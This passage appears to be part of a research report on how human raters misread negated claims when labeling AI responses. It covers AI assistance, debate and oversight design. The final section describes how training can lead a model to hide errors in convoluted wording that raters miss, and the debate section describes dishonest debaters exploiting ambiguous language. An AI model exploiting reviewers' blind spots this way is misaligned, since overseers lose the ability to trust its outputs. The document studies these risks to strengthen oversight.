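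The developer spends the most per pair on the 900 pairs about health, law or money, where a wrong label could do the most harm. Each of these gets an affirmative rewrite and an independent check, which together cost 75 cents. The other 1,500 pairs each get a comprehension question, which costs 30 cents. We assume that 1% of the rewrites are wrong and that the question prevents a third of the errors.

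| Pairs | Treatment | Cost | Expected errors before | Expected errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 high-stakes | Checked rewrite | $675 | 108 | 44 |
| 1,500 others | Comprehension question | $450 | 180 | 120 |
| 600 not found | None | $0 | 72 | 72 |

Including the search, the plan costs $1,958 and prevents about 124 errors. Two extra raters, at five minutes each, would cost $2.50 per pair. Spending the $2,000 on extra raters for random pairs would prevent about 29 errors, only two of them on negated claims. Assigning the extra raters only to pairs that the reader had identified would prevent about 37 errors.

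The developer should first rewrite any construction that most raters misread, whatever its subject, because extra votes would make those labels worse. For other constructions, rewriting costs less per error prevented than the comprehension question if the question prevents fewer than about a quarter of the errors, so the developer should try the question on a small set of matched items before paying for 1,500.

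## Using AI assistance and debate when raters misread claims

An AI model could take over some of the work in that budget, such as finding the decisive claims and restating them. The strongest models make fewer errors than people on some of the hardest sentences, but they can still misread a plain "not" under some phrasings of the question. Raters also tend to accept an AI's wrong verdicts. In the most informative experiment so far, quoted evidence helped raters more than verdicts did.

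### How well AI models read these claims

Amouyal and colleagues asked people and 31 AI models the same questions about depth-charge sentences. People were right 28% of the time, while GPT-5 scored 83%, o3 64% and GPT-4.1 63%. The models had the whole sentence available, but people saw one word at a time, so the gap probably overstates the models' advantage over a rater who can reread. More reasoning did not reliably help. It raised o3's score by 8 points, barely changed GPT-5's and lowered a mid-sized DeepSeek model's by 22.

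Some of these scores may come from a tendency to answer "yes". A tiny Gemma model scored 65% on depth-charge sentences, above o3, but less than 50% on each of the six other kinds of sentence. In the paper's examples, the right answer is "yes" for the depth-charge question and "no" for nearly all the others.

Results for the same model can also vary widely between tasks. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave six models sets of rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true". In formal logic, "not" can have several meanings in such rules. Under one meaning, y counts as false if nobody can prove it, while under another, y may stay undetermined. When the prompt specified which meaning applied, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 questions correctly. Three smaller open-weight models scored between 31% and 74%.

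Yet in the tests from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that add a negation to a question, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer only 60.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna only 48.0%. A model fails this test if it answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" These questions are strange, and a model may in effect treat the "not" as a mistake, much as readers seem to do with depth-charge sentences. The tests also required the models to produce an answer, whereas an assistant for raters would mostly judge existing claims.

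An AI model filtered badly formed questions out of this test, and three of the researchers checked 240 questions by hand. The model agreed with the human majority on grammar 96.7% of the time, but on the scope of the negation only 84.6% of the time. The three researchers also found scope harder, agreeing unanimously on 77.1% of questions, compared with 99.6% for grammar. Many of their disagreements involved "never", which can add a claim about time. An assistant that flags scope errors will therefore sometimes disagree with careful readers, and it won't always be wrong when it does.

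The wording of the instruction also matters. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models what follows from claims containing "probably", "might" or "must", with reasoning turned off or kept low where possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 17.5% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". But Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that…?" can invite agreement, so a "yes" may mean "yes, it is correct". The result is therefore weak evidence of misreading, but it is a good reason to ask an assistant "Does the response state that ibuprofen is safe?" rather than a negative question.

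Many of the models also leaned towards one answer. Only nine of the 29 got more than half right both on questions where the answer was "yes" and on questions where it was "no". A developer should therefore test an assistant on both kinds of question.

There is less evidence about the AI models that score text. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reported that automatic measures of text quality were insensitive to negation. *reWordBench* (2025) showed that leading reward models are brittle under small wording changes that should not affect their judgements. Neither result shows how current AI judges handle matched affirmative and negated claims. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models did significantly worse on negated prompts than on affirmative ones, even though the negation consistently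 shifted their preferences between the two possible answers, which suggests that the problem may arise late in the models' processing.

An AI judge also needs the relevant facts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an answer stating that the cost of adding a floor to a house "could not be determined" from the documents provided. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it caught the error when it was also given the documents, which included a price range. Across a larger set of claims, adding the source raised three judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good and bad claims) from 57–59% to 78–80%. Claims that something is missing or unknown are common in AI responses, and nobody can check them from the response alone.

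None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. A developer who has a set of matched items can check this by running the items through the assistant, with the prompt planned for actual use, before raters see any of its output.

### What raters do with an assistant's help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of assisted rating at Google DeepMind. Raters from Prolific judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate, and the researchers compared their answers with labels from high-quality raters. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers sampled it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid samples that agreed with that verdict.

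The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences.

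| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so they brought no significant gain overall. Only evidence without a verdict significantly raised overall accuracy. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with a majority vote of evidence-assisted raters gave 91.3% accuracy.

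Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may be due to practice, because the assisted ratings came from a later round with raters from the same pool. In a third round, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%. By then, evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the full output with the AI's confidence made raters worse. A developer who introduces an assistant should therefore keep some raters unassisted and repeat the comparison every few months.

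Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people much more time, about 20 minutes to research each question online. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Before researching a question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

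The suggestions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting all of them would have worked slightly better than 20 minutes of research. Experts later judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the questions it had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

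Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took that as support. They moved further towards its right answers than its wrong ones, so the research had some value. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had seemed to show people and AI working well together. They suggest that its participants may have answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest, a strategy that raises accuracy without catching the AI's mistakes.

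Misreading a "not" may be easier to fix than these participants' lack of expert knowledge, because the rater already has all the necessary words in view. The closest equivalent to evidence without a verdict would be to show the rater the exact sentence beside the relevant facts and let them decide what the sentence means, but no experiment here tested that.

Jain and colleagues' other idea, sending people only the items on which the AI is unsure, may work less well for negation. In the Madrid experiment, the more confident open-source models were in their original answer, the more likely they were to repeat it after a negation. If an assistant has the same weakness, it could be confidently wrong about negated versions of familiar facts, and those claims would never reach a person.

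### How a wrong restatement misleads raters

Suppose an assistant summarises "At 32 weeks, ibuprofen is not safe" as "The response tells the user that ibuprofen is safe." A rater who would have read the original correctly now expects dangerous advice. If the rater glances back to check, they see the words "ibuprofen" and "safe", which seem to confirm the summary, and they reject a correct warning. This example extrapolates from Recchia and colleagues' participants, who also looked for contradictions and often missed them.

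A simple calculation shows how an assistant can make individual raters better and the final labels worse. Suppose raters misread 12% of negated claims on their own, the assistant restates 5% of claims wrongly, and raters accept its restatement 80% of the time. Otherwise they rely on their own reading. Their error rate is then

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.12 = 6.4\%$$

or about half of what it was. But on the claims that the assistant gets wrong, the error rate rises from 12% to 82%. As with a bad rewrite, voting removes few of these errors. A majority of three assisted raters is wrong on 4.8% of claims, compared with 4.0% for three unassisted raters whose errors are independent.

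It is safer to ask raters a comprehension question before showing them the assistant's answer. The assistant answers the same question separately, and a careful second reader checks the claim only if the two answers differ. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people for a decision before showing them AI advice reduced over-reliance.

With the same error rates and independent errors, the rater and assistant disagree on about 16% of claims:

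$$0.12 \times 0.95 + 0.88 \times 0.05 = 15.8\%$$

If a rater misreads 12% of claims, an AI assistant misreads 5%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.6%. If a second reader then settles 95% of the disagreements correctly, the final error rate is 1.4%. This estimate depends heavily on independence. If the rater also misreads every claim that the assistant misreads, they will agree on the wrong reading of 5% of claims, and the second reader won't be asked to check them.

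Comparing answers this way should be especially useful for depth-charge sentences, since most raters misread them in the same way and a strong model often reads them correctly. The second reader should then consider both the literal meaning and what the writer probably intended. An assistant that reports only the literal meaning of "No symptom is too mild to be overlooked" would present sensible but badly worded advice as a recommendation to ignore symptoms.

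### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who would miss a flaw can recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

Two models, Alice and Bob, debate the meaning of the sentence from the other ibuprofen response, "At 32 weeks, ibuprofen is not unsafe." Alice argues that it warns the user against the drug, and Bob argues that it calls the drug safe. A judge who has read "not unsafe" as "unsafe" will side with Alice at first. Bob can then narrow the dispute to whether the sentence asserts or denies that the drug is unsafe. Many judges will notice the "not" at that point.

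Some won't. One proposed form of debate allows for this by assuming that the judge's systematic errors are rare, without assuming that anyone knows where they are. If $\mu$ is some distribution of questions and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 1%, the assumption is

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[\text{the judge is wrong about } x] \le \varepsilon$$

Bob, whose role is to refute Alice, then chooses a rule that selects up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions in $\mu$. Whenever the judge answers one of these questions in the debate, Bob may replace the answer with any other. If both models argue perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would still succeed if any $\varepsilon$ share of the judge's answers were wrong.

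Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1% and questions about double negatives make up 0.5% of $\mu$. Bob can then override the judge on all of them, so he can correct the judge's misreading of "not unsafe" and defeat Alice's false claim. But he can also override a judge who correctly agrees with Alice that the sentence calls the drug safe. In that case, Alice needs evidence that doesn't depend on the double negative, such as a later sentence in which the response recommends a dose.

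A complete list of the questions Bob would override would be impossibly long, so the proposed solution is to freeze a copy of Bob at the start and ask it about each question as it arises. Sampling questions from $\mu$ shows whether the copy overrides too many. However, the frozen copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, which may be unrealistic.

The allowance may also be too generous, because any single debate involves only a tiny share of all possible questions. If Bob can choose the rule after learning the topic, and questions about ibuprofen in pregnancy make up less than 1% of $\mu$, he could override every answer on the subject and leave an honest Alice with nothing to argue from.

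Another unsolved problem is whether $\mu$ should describe the questions people normally face or the ones trained debaters end up asking. Suppose judges misread 60% of double negatives. If double negatives make up 0.5% of ordinary questions, they add only 0.3 percentage points to the judge's overall error rate. But if Alice learns to phrase half of the decisive questions that way, the judge will be wrong on at least 30% of them. If $\mu$ describes the debaters' questions, the assumption of a 1% error rate is then false. If $\mu$ describes ordinary questions, the assumption may still hold, but Bob can override half of the decisive answers, so the human judge has much less influence.

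A developer can at least measure the problem for negated claims. It can record the questions that trained debaters ask, count how many contain negations or quantifiers, and test judges on a sample with an answer key. Many other questions that debates are meant to settle have no answer key.

AISI's research agenda mentions experiments from 2020 in which dishonest human debaters could win by using ambiguous language. A debater could claim that "all the drugs are not safe", meaning "none are safe" while making the argument and "not all are safe" when challenged. The researchers proposed cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier snapshot of the opponent. If the snapshot has to state which reading it meant, the opponent can't switch later. AISI notes that more recent experiments with human debaters have not used cross-examination and lists testing it as an open problem. It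 also asks for experiments on whether small changes to the inputs can alter the outcome of such procedures. An obvious test would be to add or remove a "not" without changing the overall meaning.

The experiments covered here give little reason to expect simple debates to help much. The opposing outputs in Jain and colleagues' study made no reliable difference. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who consulted GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw its arguments for both sides were right 73% of the time. The model alone scored 75%. In both studies, each side argued only once and could not reply to the other, so longer debates might do better.

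Jain and colleagues also read earlier work as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not. But a rater who misreads a sentence usually has the whole text already. For a single negated claim, a comprehension question takes less work than a debate and probably works as well. Debate is more promising for a long response in which nobody has yet identified the claim that matters.

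### Whether training concentrates the errors that raters miss

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that optimisation leaves behind the mistakes reviewers miss. Its argument mainly concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Raters also make systematic errors when reading negated claims, but the criteria for success are clear because most such claims have a definite meaning and a developer can write an answer key.

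The argument about selection does not depend on unclear criteria, though. Suppose that 5% of a model's wrong responses hide the error in a convoluted sentence and the rest state it plainly. Raters miss 60% of the convoluted errors and 10% of the plain ones. After $k$ rounds in which only the responses that raters accept survive, the convoluted share of the remaining errors is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6^k}{0.05 \times 0.6^k + 0.95 \times 0.1^k}$$

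The convoluted share of the remaining errors rises from 5% to 24% after one round of filtering and 65% after two. The total number of errors falls from 100 to about 13 and then 3, so raters are still useful. But training teaches the model to write more of whatever raters accept, so the model may produce more convoluted errors than simple filtering would leave.

Raters' dislike of convoluted writing and the possible bias towards affirmative wording work in the opposite direction. The argument therefore applies most clearly to constructions that raters misread in the response's favour and don't mind reading. It may apply better to a fluent "not unsafe" than to a sentence with many negatives. None of the studies covered here has tested whether models move towards such wording.

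An AI assistant could weaken this selection by catching errors that people miss, but only if its blind spots differ from theirs. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights, data and training can make AI systems' errors more correlated than people's. An assistant built from the same model that wrote the response may misread its sentences as the raters do, or in a way that model has learned to exploit. Using a model from another developer may reduce the overlap, and running both assistants on the same matched items would show by how much.

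A developer can also test the selection argument by sampling wrong responses that raters accepted early in training and near the end. Careful readers then mark the responses in which the error depends on a negated or logically complex claim. If the marked share rises from 5% to 24%, as in the example, the developer should add those constructions to the audit and stop relying on ordinary preference labels for them.
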